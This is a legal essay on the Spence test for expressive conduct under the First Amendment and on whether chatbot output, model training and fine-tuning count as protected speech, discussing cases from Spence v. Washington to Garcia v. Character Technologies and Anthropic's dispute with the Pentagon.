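# The Spence Test for Expressive Conduct and First Amendment Protection for AI

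## The Spence test and how the Supreme Court has changed it

US courts use the two-part Spence test to decide whether conduct, as distinct from words, communicates enough to count as speech under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". The court asks whether the person meant to convey a particularized message and whether the people watching were likely to understand it. The test is named after *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a flag in a window. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) declined to assume that a chatbot's output is speech.

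How hard a law is to defend in court depends largely on whether what it regulates counts as speech. Courts review laws at three main levels. Strict scrutiny, the usual standard for laws that restrict speech because of its content, requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, and it requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Laws that restrict no protected speech get rational basis review, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, and they nearly always survive.

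*Chiles v. Salazar* shows that the level of scrutiny a law receives can depend on whether a court classifies what it regulates as conduct or speech. Colorado barred licensed counselors from giving minors "conversion therapy", which is treatment intended to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor whose therapy consists only of talk, challenged the law. *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment* recounts that the lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under rational basis review. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech. The justices sent the case back for strict scrutiny and, SCOTUSblog reported, strongly hinted that the ban would fail it.

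### From a flag in a window to a flag on fire

On May 10, 1970, Harold Spence, a college student in Seattle, hung his own American flag upside down from his apartment window, with a large peace symbol in removable black tape on each side. Three police officers saw it. Spence met them at the door and offered to take it down, but they seized the flag and arrested him. The state charged him under an "improper use" law that banned displaying a flag with a word, figure or design on it. He testified that he was protesting the US invasion of Cambodia and the killings of students at Kent State University a few days earlier, and that he wanted people to know "that I thought America stood for peace". A jury convicted him, and the court gave him a suspended ten-day sentence and a $75 fine.

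The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It based its finding of intent on Spence's testimony, which the state never disputed, and looked to context to decide whether viewers would likely understand his message. People had long used flags to convey ideas, and Spence displayed his within days of the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings. The Court acknowledged that by 1974 a student's upside-down flag might seem "nothing more than bizarre behavior", but said most people would have understood the point in May 1970. It did not require proof that anyone had. The evidence left open that the three officers were the only people who ever saw the flag, but that was enough because the second part of the test concerns what viewers were likely to understand.

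The Spence test comes from a sentence that the Court wrote as a finding about one student: "An intent to convey a particularized message was present", and the likelihood was great that viewers would understand it. The justices did not make these two facts requirements for every later case, though they came closer to doing so fifteen years later in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989).

During the 1984 Republican National Convention, Gregory Lee Johnson marched through Dallas with about a hundred demonstrators and burned a flag in front of City Hall. Texas convicted him of desecrating a venerated object and sentenced him to a year in prison and a $2,000 fine. To decide whether the First Amendment applied to the burning at all, the U.S. Supreme Court recast the *Spence* finding as two questions, which it said it had been asking all along, and answered yes to both. Johnson had burned the flag at the climax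 of a political protest, as the party was renominating Ronald Reagan, and the Court found the political character of the act "both intentional and overwhelmingly apparent". The majority added that an act involving a flag is not always expressive and that whether it is depends on the context.

### O'Brien and the reason for the law

Conduct that passes the Spence test may still be punishable. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Spence*, agreed that the taped flag was a form of communication but would still have upheld the conviction. Whether the government can punish such conduct depends mostly on its reason for regulating, and the leading case on that point is older than *Spence*.

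On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, before a crowd that included FBI agents. Congress had recently made it a crime to destroy such a card knowingly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the justices rejected the idea that a "limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever the actor means to express something. They then assumed, without deciding, that O'Brien's act was communicative enough, and upheld his conviction all the same. A law that regulates conduct and only incidentally restricts speech is valid, they held, on four conditions:

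1. The law is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

The draft-card law met all four requirements. Congress has the power to raise armies, and the cards proved that a man had registered, helped draft boards reach him and reminded him to report a change of address. The law applied whether he burned his card in private or before a crowd, so the government was punishing only what the U.S. Supreme Court called the "noncommunicative impact" of the act. O'Brien objected that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters, and both committee reports gave the objection some support by describing the destruction of draft cards as defiance. The justices held that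 what a few legislators had said about an otherwise valid law was not a reason to strike it down.

Texas's flag law did not qualify for this milder review because it failed the third condition. The state said it wanted to prevent breaches of the peace, but nobody had disturbed the peace or threatened to. It also wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity, but the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that this interest concerned what the burning communicates. Texas allowed people to burn a worn-out flag to dispose of it, which is the method federal law prefers, and guilt depended on whether the person knew that the act would seriously offend others. Since the state was punishing Johnson for his message, its interest had to survive "the most exacting scrutiny", and it did not. O'Brien and Johnson had both burned something to make a political point, but O'Brien lost and Johnson won because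 the two laws had different aims.

### Hurley and FAIR

The two questions work for a protester with a single clear point but poorly for an abstract painter. A dispute over a parade in the 1990s exposed this problem.

The private veterans' council that ran Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade refused to admit GLIB, a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans who wanted to march behind their own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered the council to admit them under a state law against discrimination in places open to the public. The trial judge found it "impossible to discern any specific expressive purpose" in the parade because it mixed patriotic, commercial, religious and other themes. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Souter wrote that "a narrow, succinctly articulable message is not a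 condition of constitutional protection". If it were, he reasoned, the First Amendment would never protect the paintings of Jackson Pollock, the music of Arnold Schoenberg or the nonsense verse of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The council also did not lose protection by combining many voices or presenting messages that other people had created.

It is unclear how far this passage changes the *Spence* test. Souter cited *Spence* for the phrase "particularized message", but only as a comparison, and did not overrule it. His three examples all come from recognized arts, and one is a poem, which courts would protect anyway because it consists of words. A parade is also meant to be watched. The passage therefore gives little help in deciding whether the First Amendment protects an act that ordinarily expresses nothing.

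In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), or *FAIR*, an association of law schools challenged the Solomon Amendment, a federal statute that withdrew funds from universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The schools wanted to restrict recruiters on campus to protest the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court ruled for the government without dissent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the First Amendment protects only conduct that is "inherently expressive". Someone who sees an Army recruiter holding interviews away from the law school cannot tell whether the school disapproves of the military, its rooms are full or the recruiter preferred to be elsewhere. The school has to explain its message, and Roberts took the need for that explanation as strong evidence that the conduct was not expressive enough for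 protection. Otherwise, he reasoned, people could turn any conduct into speech "simply by talking about it", and a court would have to test the tax code against the First Amendment whenever someone announced that he was refusing to pay income tax to express disapproval of the Internal Revenue Service.

The law schools would have lost even if their conduct had been expressive, because the statute satisfied *O'Brien*. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated a lenient reading of *O'Brien*'s fourth condition, under which a restriction counts as essential if the government's interest "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation".

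*Hurley* and *FAIR* do not directly contradict each other. The message may be vague under *Hurley*, but under *FAIR* the conduct must convey it without accompanying speech to explain it. The *FAIR* requirement is harder to apply than it looks, because *Spence* and *Johnson* both relied on context, which in *Johnson* included speeches, leaflets and a chanting crowd. Courts must distinguish words that help viewers understand what an act already means from words that supply its whole meaning. *FAIR* gives little guidance on this beyond contrasting flag burning with where military recruiters hold interviews.

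### The appeals courts divide

The federal appeals courts, or circuits, which sit just below the Supreme Court, disagree about how much of the first question survives after *Hurley*. *A Gricean Theory of Expressive Conduct*, Stillman's 2023 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, traces the disagreement to the Supreme Court's silence. *Johnson* was the only majority opinion after *Spence* to apply the two questions. In 2009, for instance, the justices held that a city engages in expressive conduct when it displays a donated monument in a park, even though passersby may interpret the monument in different ways, and they did not mention *Spence*. Stillman suggests that either the test survives with a narrower scope than the justices have ever stated or they have dropped it without saying so.

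According to Stillman, the Second and Ninth Circuits still require both elements of the *Spence* test. The Second Circuit held in 2018 that the First Amendment does not apply to conduct without an intent to convey a particularized message. The Third Circuit had departed furthest from this approach in 2002, when it concluded that *Hurley* had "eliminated" the particularized message requirement. The Tenth Circuit has observed more cautiously that *Spence* is sometimes too demanding.

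The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, uses a looser version of the test. In *Holloman v. Harland* (2004), which involved a student who silently raised a fist during the Pledge of Allegiance, the court read *Hurley* as having "liberalized" the test. Under this version, it is enough that a reasonable person would see "some sort of message" in the conduct, even if observers could not agree on what the message was. Claims can still fail under this version, as one did in *Burns v. Town of Palm Beach* (2021), where a homeowner wanted to replace his beachfront mansion with a larger one in a midcentury modern style. The court held that the design was not expressive conduct, partly because walls and plants would hide the house from people who might otherwise have seen a message in it.

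The Fifth Circuit is still working out its position, in a case about a charity drag show that the president of West Texas A&M University canceled in 2023. A panel sided with the student organizers in August 2025. According to FIRE, the free-speech group that represents the students, the majority followed *Hurley* and found it sufficient that the performers intended "some message, even if nearly opaque or perhaps smeared". Judge James Ho used *FAIR*'s term in his dissent, writing that "Drag is not inherently expressive" (quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Fifth Circuit halts West Texas A&M drag show ban*, 2025). He thought that whether drag is expressive depended on the particular show, performers and audience. The full court vacated the panel's decision that October, as Bloomberg Government's *West Texas A&M Drag Show Ban to Get Full 5th Circuit Rehearing* (2025) reported. It then voted to hear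 a later appeal in the same dispute without a panel, and outside groups led by the National Coalition Against Censorship (2026) filed a brief for the students in July 2026.

Stillman's own remedy, which draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, keeps the Spence test's requirement of intent but drops the particularized message. An act would be expressive if the actor openly and deliberately reveals to an audience an intent to produce a psychological response in them. The response need not be a thought, so the definition covers instrumental music and dance, which may convey emotion but no idea.

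### Pure speech and expressive conduct

The Spence test applies to acts. Spoken and written words are pure speech, and courts usually treat films, books and video games the same way, so a novelist never has to pass the test. Pure speech also tends to get stronger protection. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that government "generally has a freer hand in restricting expressive conduct" than in restricting words. In *Chiles*, Justice Gorsuch held that the spoken word does not lose protection just because a state can describe it as therapy. He called it "perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

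Using words does not guarantee strict scrutiny, however. The Solomon Amendment required some law schools to send emails and post notices on behalf of military recruiters, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated that compelled speech as incidental to a rule about conduct. Chief Justice Roberts compared it to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A court therefore has to classify the law as well as the act, because even when a person has used only words, the law may be aimed at what those words were used to do.

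## Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech

A chatbot answers in words, which courts usually protect without applying the Spence test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's words get the same treatment. On May 21, 2025, she allowed product liability and negligence claims over the death of fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III to proceed.

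Setzer had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversing with artificial characters. He became attached to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app's output, meaning whatever the model produces in answer to a prompt, was speech that its users had a right to receive. At that stage of a case, the judge has no evidence yet and takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

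### How Judge Conway reasoned

Conway first let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights. A party normally cannot assert someone else's rights, but courts make an exception for sellers when a restriction on them would also affect their customers. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge, on behalf of young men, an Oklahoma law that let women buy beer at a younger age. Character Technologies still had to show that what its users received was speech.

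It argued that talking to one of its characters is like talking to a character in a video game or to people on social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court extended First Amendment protection to violent video games. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world, and that this "suffices to confer First Amendment protection."

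*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate their users' posts. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but a majority explained that a platform exercises editorial discretion when it compiles other people's posts into a feed. Editorial discretion is a publisher's protected choice of what to include in its compilation and what to leave out.

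Conway required the defendants to explain how a chatbot resembles protected media in the respects that justify protecting those media. She found that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind Character.AI and ChatGPT. It learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text piece by piece.

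She then turned to the Spence test. Garcia's lawyers had argued that speech requires an intent to express something. The defendants answered that this requirement belongs to the test for conduct, and Conway agreed. But courts use that test to decide whether conduct is similar enough to speech to deserve protection, and it follows, she wrote, "that speech, even pure speech, is expressive". She therefore had to decide whether the chatbot's output was expressive.

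Judge Conway relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which compared two ways of moderating posts. If people at a platform write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, it carries out their choice. But the owners might instead "hand the reins" to an AI tool, asking it to remove "hateful" content and letting it determine what counts as hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice, and she left the question open. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage of the lawsuit, but she did not rule that it isn't speech.

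### Whether words need to pass any test

The weakest step starts from the Spence test. That step is harmless if "expressive" means only that speech communicates something. Conway herself wrote that speech communicates ideas and has a message even when the message is unclear, and a chatbot's answer easily fits that description. The answer falls short only if "expressive" also means that a human chose the message, and the Spence test cannot supply that requirement for words.

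In a 2001 concurrence she quoted, a Fifth Circuit judge wrote that where speech is pure, "a particularized message has never been required". She also quoted *Holloman*, the Eleventh Circuit's raised-fist case, for the idea that the label "pure speech" or "expressive conduct" does not ultimately matter, but that sentence was about restrictions in schools. The requirement of a human choice comes from Barrett's concurrence.

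Barrett wrote only for herself, as FIRE (2025) pointed out in a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, and she said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. FIRE's main argument was that arranging words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there is. It also argued that a court using the Spence test has to consider the intent of whoever performs the expressive act. In FIRE's view, that is the company that develops and trains the model.

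Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected on other grounds. Clay Calvert wrote in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Barrett was concerned with the removal of other people's posts, while Character.AI produces new words. He added that it was odd to ask whether anyone had made an editorial decision, because the defendants had relied on their users' right to receive speech. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) used the Spence test to argue that if burning a flag can count as speech because it conveys a message, it would be strange to exclude actual words that convey one.

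The critics are right that the Spence test gives a court no reason to exclude a chatbot's words, but that does not establish that the First Amendment protects them. Courts developed the rule that words need not pass the test in cases where a person had chosen the words, so they had no occasion to ask whether the rule applies when no person has. The question remained unresolved in *Garcia* because the parties settled in January 2026 and no appeals court ruled on Conway's reasoning.

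### The developer as speaker

If protected speech needs a speaker who has rights, the developer is an obvious candidate. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested in a short 2023 essay that in many common cases a model's output is its creators' speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 article by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest argument against this view.

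Salib accepts that people can speak through software. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state, used it to comment on how ordinary people come to do evil. Such a game may generate some scenes at random, but the designer has to keep them consistent with the message. Similarly, a person can express support for Donald Trump by programming a social media bot to repost praise of him, but a bot that reposted everything it found would not communicate that support.

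According to Salib, the developer of a general-purpose model wants it to produce text on nearly any subject and from nearly any point of view. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, for example, but he doubts that any engineer at OpenAI had anything to say about them. Some answers will match what the developer believes, but Salib attributes this to the large number of answers and compares it to a stopped watch showing the right time twice a day.

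He also doubts that a developer could make a model stick to one message. Engineers do not write the rules that determine its output. The model acquires them in training, from so much text that it can discuss almost anything before anyone tries to narrow it down. Developers can then shape its values, knowledge or style by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material or on people's ratings of its answers. A model fine-tuned to hold Buddhist values would still discuss the weather and the history of the Yucatán. Salib compares this to raising a child. A girl whose mother has taught her to be kind may say that she loves her Aunt Jennifer, and nobody would take this as a statement by the mother, who may dislike Aunt Jennifer. (He treats separately the question of whether the act of fine-tuning is itself expressive.)

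In Salib's smallest example, he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for its favorite Beatle, and it answered Paul. If everyone who built Claude prefers George, Anthropic has no claim under the strict version of the Spence test. It fails the first question because it never intended to convey that Paul McCartney is the best Beatle. It also fails the second, because a user who reads "Paul" understands the word but learns nothing about what Anthropic thinks.

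The Eleventh Circuit's looser version of the test is more favorable to the company, because a reasonable reader would see some sort of message in the answer. Anthropic could add that it meant to offer a conversational partner with opinions, whatever they turned out to be, and that *Hurley* does not require a narrow message. But the parade organizers in *Hurley* had at least chosen who could march, and the case does not settle whether such a general intention would make every answer the company's own speech. The looser version binds Conway's court, and she cited the cases behind it, but she never applied the two parts of the Spence test to the chatbot's output.

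### Certainty and intent

Austin and Levy (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Speech Certainty* by arguing that something is a person's speech only if that person knows what he said when he said it. They believe the First Amendment has always assumed this, and that nobody needed to spell it out until machine learning let people "speak" without knowing what they had said.

They illustrate the point with two imaginary photo-sharing apps meant to publish only pictures of plums. The first follows a rule its programmer wrote, which is to publish any image that is at least 70 percent purple. It will let some eggplants through, but the programmer knows exactly what rule it applies. The second uses a machine-learning model that identifies plums correctly 88 percent of the time. The model learned its own rules from labeled examples, and its programmer cannot say when or why it will publish a peach.

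Austin and Levy argue that the second app fails both Spence questions. The programmer cannot intend a message through conduct she cannot predict, and a user who sees a plum next to an eggplant will not conclude that the app disapproves of eggplants. They admit that the answer to the second question might change if a court looked at everything the app publishes instead of at single posts. The example applies only partly to chatbots, because a plum filter can give a wrong answer, whereas a question about a favorite Beatle has no right one. As with the app's programmer, though, nobody at the company knows what the chatbot will say next.

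In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) replies that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and that nobody knows every view contained in a large library. Both examples are weaker objections than they seem, because a chatbot's answer usually reaches the user before anyone at the company has seen it. Pollock could see the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone. Austin and Levy also discuss a bookseller who has not read all his stock, and they count his selection as speech because he knows which books he put on sale.

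*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that whether something is speech depends on intent. A black armband worn to protest the Vietnam War was speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not, because only the armband was meant to express something. The paper finds no such intent behind the output of large general-purpose models, since developers influence what kinds of answers a model gives but do not control specific ones. Companies also tend to disown the answers. Google, for example, tells users that suggestions from its Gemini model do not represent Google's views, which would make it awkward for the company to claim in court that those suggestions are its speech.

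The paper is less convincing when it compares models to parrots and says that they don't understand what they produce. Philosophers and computer scientists could dispute that claim at length, and the legal argument does not depend on it. Atkinson and colleagues would deny protection even to a self-aware parrot that meant what it said, because they also require a human speaker. They make an exception when developers direct a model to produce a particular output, and accept that this output may be speech.

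### The case for the developer

Barthold thinks that these writers look for human choices in the wrong place. A developer decides what text a model learns from, what goals to train it toward and what it should refuse to do, and he regards these as editorial choices like a newspaper editor's. FIRE makes the same argument in answer to Barrett, saying that nobody simply hands control to a model, because people have already taught it how to evaluate content. On this view, a developer need not foresee each answer. Barthold writes that it is enough if "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain", and that the court should then ask only whether the end product is expressive.

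His best evidence is a scandal from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google because they took the images to reflect its opinions, and Google soon changed the results. The episode supports his argument in part, because it shows that a developer's choices can affect a whole class of outputs and that the public notices, but it does not show that Google meant to express anything through the images. The company paused the feature because the images were inaccurate, which suggests that it had not intended them.

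The developer's claim is therefore stronger for some outputs than for others. When a company trains a model to refuse requests for hate speech, the refusal carries out a decision people made, much like the first of Barrett's two algorithms. A decision of that kind is much harder to find behind the choice of Paul over George. A rule that any human choice "somewhere along the chain" makes an output the developer's speech would treat the two answers alike, and so would a rule that no output ever is.

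Lyons calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". He argues that courts have never made human authorship a condition of protection, and he cites corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, as well as *Brown*, where the player's actions help produce what appears on the screen. But each of these has people behind it. An anonymous pamphlet has an unnamed author, and designers made the games in *Brown*. On Salib's reading of the Supreme Court's cases, companies have speech rights only on behalf of the people who make them up, so a company cannot turn output that was no person's speech into protected speech. Lyons has shown that courts do not require an identifiable author, but not that they would protect speech with no author at all. His argument about readers is stronger, since their right to receive information may not depend on who wrote the text.

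### The user as speaker

The user may have a better claim to be the speaker. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued that AI is the user's instrument, so a government that forbids certain outputs is regulating the user. FIRE similarly describes a chatbot's output as a collaboration, because it depends on what the user asks for and how the conversation develops.

Salib answers with a story in which Amber challenges her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain, and the mistake is hers because the poem is hers. GPT-4 actually wrote the haiku at Salib's request, and he sees no reason why requesting it should make it his speech. People usually ask a chatbot for something because they do not already have it, so in Salib's view the user is a listener, whose rights are real but weaker than a speaker's.

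Salib allows that the user sometimes speaks. If Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, the chant is her speech. Someone who asks a model for a political slogan, reads it and posts it is also speaking. A user who tells a model to repeat a text word for word is using it as a scribe. Many ordinary uses fall between these cases, such as having a model turn a detailed outline into paragraphs. Salib would treat the paragraphs as the user's speech only once the user accepts them. This rule is clear, but under it a law that stops the model from ever producing the paragraphs would not implicate the user's rights as a speaker, even if the user supplied every idea in them.

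### The model as speaker

Hardly anyone now argues that the model itself has rights. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton raised the possibility in their 2016 article *Siri-ously?* and found little in existing law to rule it out, since a sufficiently advanced AI could contribute to democratic culture and the search for truth. Salib replies that Belgians can contribute to both as well, but the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights.

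Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. She took the phrase from a 1983 Eleventh Circuit decision about a talking cat named Blackie. FIRE objected that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, because the rights at stake were those of developers and users.

### Who would have to prove a human contribution

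By 2026 the debate had turned to how courts would apply a rule that protects output only when a human has contributed enough to it. Atkinson and colleagues had suggested a simple version, in which protection depends on whether a human was directly involved. In Salib's version, it depends on whether someone has adopted the words as his own. Barthold considers any such rule unworkable because courts would have to decide how much human choice is enough.

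Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, also sees a problem of evidence. Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, imagines a state that requires a label on election messages written by machines but exempts the same messages if a person wrote or adopted them. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting messages that the volunteer has never seen. A court would need a standard for whether that one instruction counts as adoption. It would also need to decide whether the government must prove that no person wrote or adopted a message, or the speaker must prove that someone did.

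The available tools cannot settle the matter. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of machine-written text in 2023 because it was not accurate enough, and researchers have found that such detectors disproportionately misclassify writing by non-native English speakers. A file's editing history can show that someone used an AI tool on it, and a digital credential can show that a real person controls an account, but neither can prove that the person stood behind a particular text. Branum expects that platforms and governments would fall back on checking whether a real person is present. Human speakers, whom the rule is supposed to leave alone, would then lose some of their anonymity, and the checks still would not establish who wrote what.

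This objection matters little in a case like *Garcia*, where nobody disputed that a model had produced the messages. Branum accepts that a court can examine prompts and edits in a single lawsuit, and that a law aimed at a known chatbot company can be applied without sorting people from machines. The difficulty arises when a rule covers everything people post online. Branum would have courts stop looking for a human author and ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the government can justify the burden.

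## Whether training, releasing or running a model is expression

A government can control AI without regulating a chatbot's words, by restricting the training of a model, the release of its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) or the computing needed to run it. Training, releasing and running a model are acts, so the Spence test fits them better than it fits a chatbot's words.

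### The initial training run

Training usually begins with a single run on a huge body of text. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from the equivalent of several hundred billion words. Salib points out that developers need text on this scale for a model to produce coherent sentences, whatever content they want from it.

The training run itself fails both parts of the Spence test. The developer intends to produce a working model rather than to convey a message, and there is no audience to receive one. A visitor to the data center would see racks of computers and could not tell whether they were training a chatbot or forecasting the weather. The developer would have to explain what the computers were doing, and under *FAIR* the need for an explanation is strong evidence that conduct is not inherently expressive.

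Developers' choice of training text has a better claim to protection. Barthold considers this choice editorial discretion, since a model's "opinions" inevitably echo that text. He reads *Hurley* as protecting the parade organizers whether or not they excluded anyone, which would mean that a developer keeps its protection even if it excludes almost nothing. xAI took a similar position in its 2026 complaint against Colorado's AI law, calling its choices in building the chatbot Grok expressive.

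In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) adds a comparison with copyright, which protects a compilation for its "selection and arrangement" even when nobody can own the items in it. He notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would behave very differently from one trained on MSNBC.

But people watched the parade in *Hurley* and read the feeds in *Moody*, while hardly anyone reads a training corpus, and many developers keep theirs secret. Much of the selection is also practical, such as removing spam and duplicates. The editorial argument is strongest for a developer that picks texts for their point of view. The maker of an all-Fox model would presumably intend the slant, and its users would probably notice. Few general-purpose models are made that way. A rule that protected every choice of data because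 some choices carry a viewpoint would go well beyond *Moody*.

### Fine-tuning

Human judgment is easier to find in fine-tuning, where people rate a model's answers or write down the values it should follow. Salib, who denies that a model's output is its developer's speech, leaves open whether fine-tuning itself is expressive. Someone who marks an answer as harmful may be communicating that the idea in it is bad, or may be acting more like a factory inspector who rejects a defective brake shoe. In a footnote, he prefers the factory comparison because the alternative would expose countless harmless laws to First Amendment challenges.

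The two descriptions are compatible. An inspector who drops a brake shoe in the reject bin is also telling coworkers that it is defective, and they understand. The inspector's act and the rater's could both pass the Spence test on a literal reading, yet nobody thinks brake safety rules restrict speech. The *O'Brien* test separates the cases better because it depends on the government's reason for regulating. A law forbidding raters to mark down answers that praise the president would target what their ratings express, while a law limiting their working hours would be unrelated to it.

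The strongest factual support for First Amendment protection comes from how Anthropic trains Claude. The company uses what it calls a constitution, a document that sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* describes it as a 30,000-word work written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Claude uses the document to generate much of its own training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

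Özden, who wrote the essay in March 2026 as a law student at Cornell, considers both writing the constitution and training a model on it expressive. The constitution is pure speech because it is a written text. Training requires people to decide whether the model is refusing too often and when to stop before it becomes preachy, and in his view those decisions make the training "inherently expressive as well".

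The first claim is hard to dispute. Frazier (2026) likewise warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents runs into the First Amendment. The second needs more support, because skilled judgment alone does not make an activity expressive. Brewers, for example, also use it to decide when to stop. Anthropic differs in that its decisions are about moral values, it has published those values, and a user who meets a refusal may well recognize them. These facts come closer to satisfying both Spence questions than anything in the initial run.

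### Whether making a protected thing is protected

A developer may not need to meet the Spence test if the First Amendment protects the finished model. Several appeals courts have held that protection for a work extends to the process of making it.

In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), Johnny Anderson challenged a California city's zoning code, which allowed no tattoo parlors. The Ninth Circuit held that both tattoos and the process of tattooing are pure speech, because courts have never distinguished the act of writing or painting from the finished work. It therefore did not apply the Spence test. Tattooing was protected even though customers often choose the design, since the court regarded both customer and tattooist as engaged in expression. The city had a real interest in preventing infections, but it could have required clean needles instead of banning the business.

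The Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to recording in *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012). Illinois had made it a felony to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even when the speakers were police officers working in public. The court reasoned that the right to publish a recording would offer little protection if the state could forbid people to make one. It held that the law was likely unconstitutional as applied to the ACLU's plan to record the police openly.

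A federal district court in Pennsylvania took the opposite approach in *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2016). Richard Fields, a student, had photographed police officers outside a house party, and Amanda Geraci had tried to film an arrest at a protest. The judge treated recording as conduct and ruled against them because neither had shown an intent to communicate anything by it. The Third Circuit reversed in 2017. It said the lower court had asked the wrong question, since people may not know what a recording is worth until they have watched it, and held that the First Amendment protects recording the police in public. (The officers themselves escaped liability because the right had not been clearly established at the time.)

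These decisions remove the need to show a message at the moment of creation, but that helps developers only if their product is speech. If Salib is right that a model's output is nobody's protected speech, training resembles building a machine more than inking a tattoo. The courts in *Alvarez* and *Fields* also relied on the public's interest in learning what officials do, which a training run does not serve. Even if training is protected, *Anderson* leaves room for regulation, because a rule against dangerous training methods might be like requiring tattooists to use clean needles.

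### Forcing Anthropic to build a different model

Özden argues that because training is expressive, the government cannot compel it. He starts from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require Lorie Smith, a web designer, to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her speech and she disagreed with their message.

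He applies it to a dispute that began in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products, and barring defense contractors from doing any business with it.

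In Özden's view, Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution and training a model on values the company rejects. He compares the finished weights to Smith's finished website. In his argument, the compulsion occurs when Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so a court would not have to decide whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. He considers this an advantage over relying on the model's outputs, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and others did in a brief supporting Anthropic. If only outputs were protected, he argues, the government might still be able to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, and then run the model itself.

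The comparison with Smith is incomplete because Colorado had agreed, for the lawsuit, that her websites were expressive. The Supreme Court therefore never had to decide what makes a product expressive, which would be the main issue in a case about a model. Özden's account of the facts is also partly inference. Anthropic had already built versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse fewer requests, and he assumes that these would still have refused to cross the company's two red lines. If the Pentagon only wanted Anthropic to lift its restrictions on an existing model, it was not compelling the company to create anything new.

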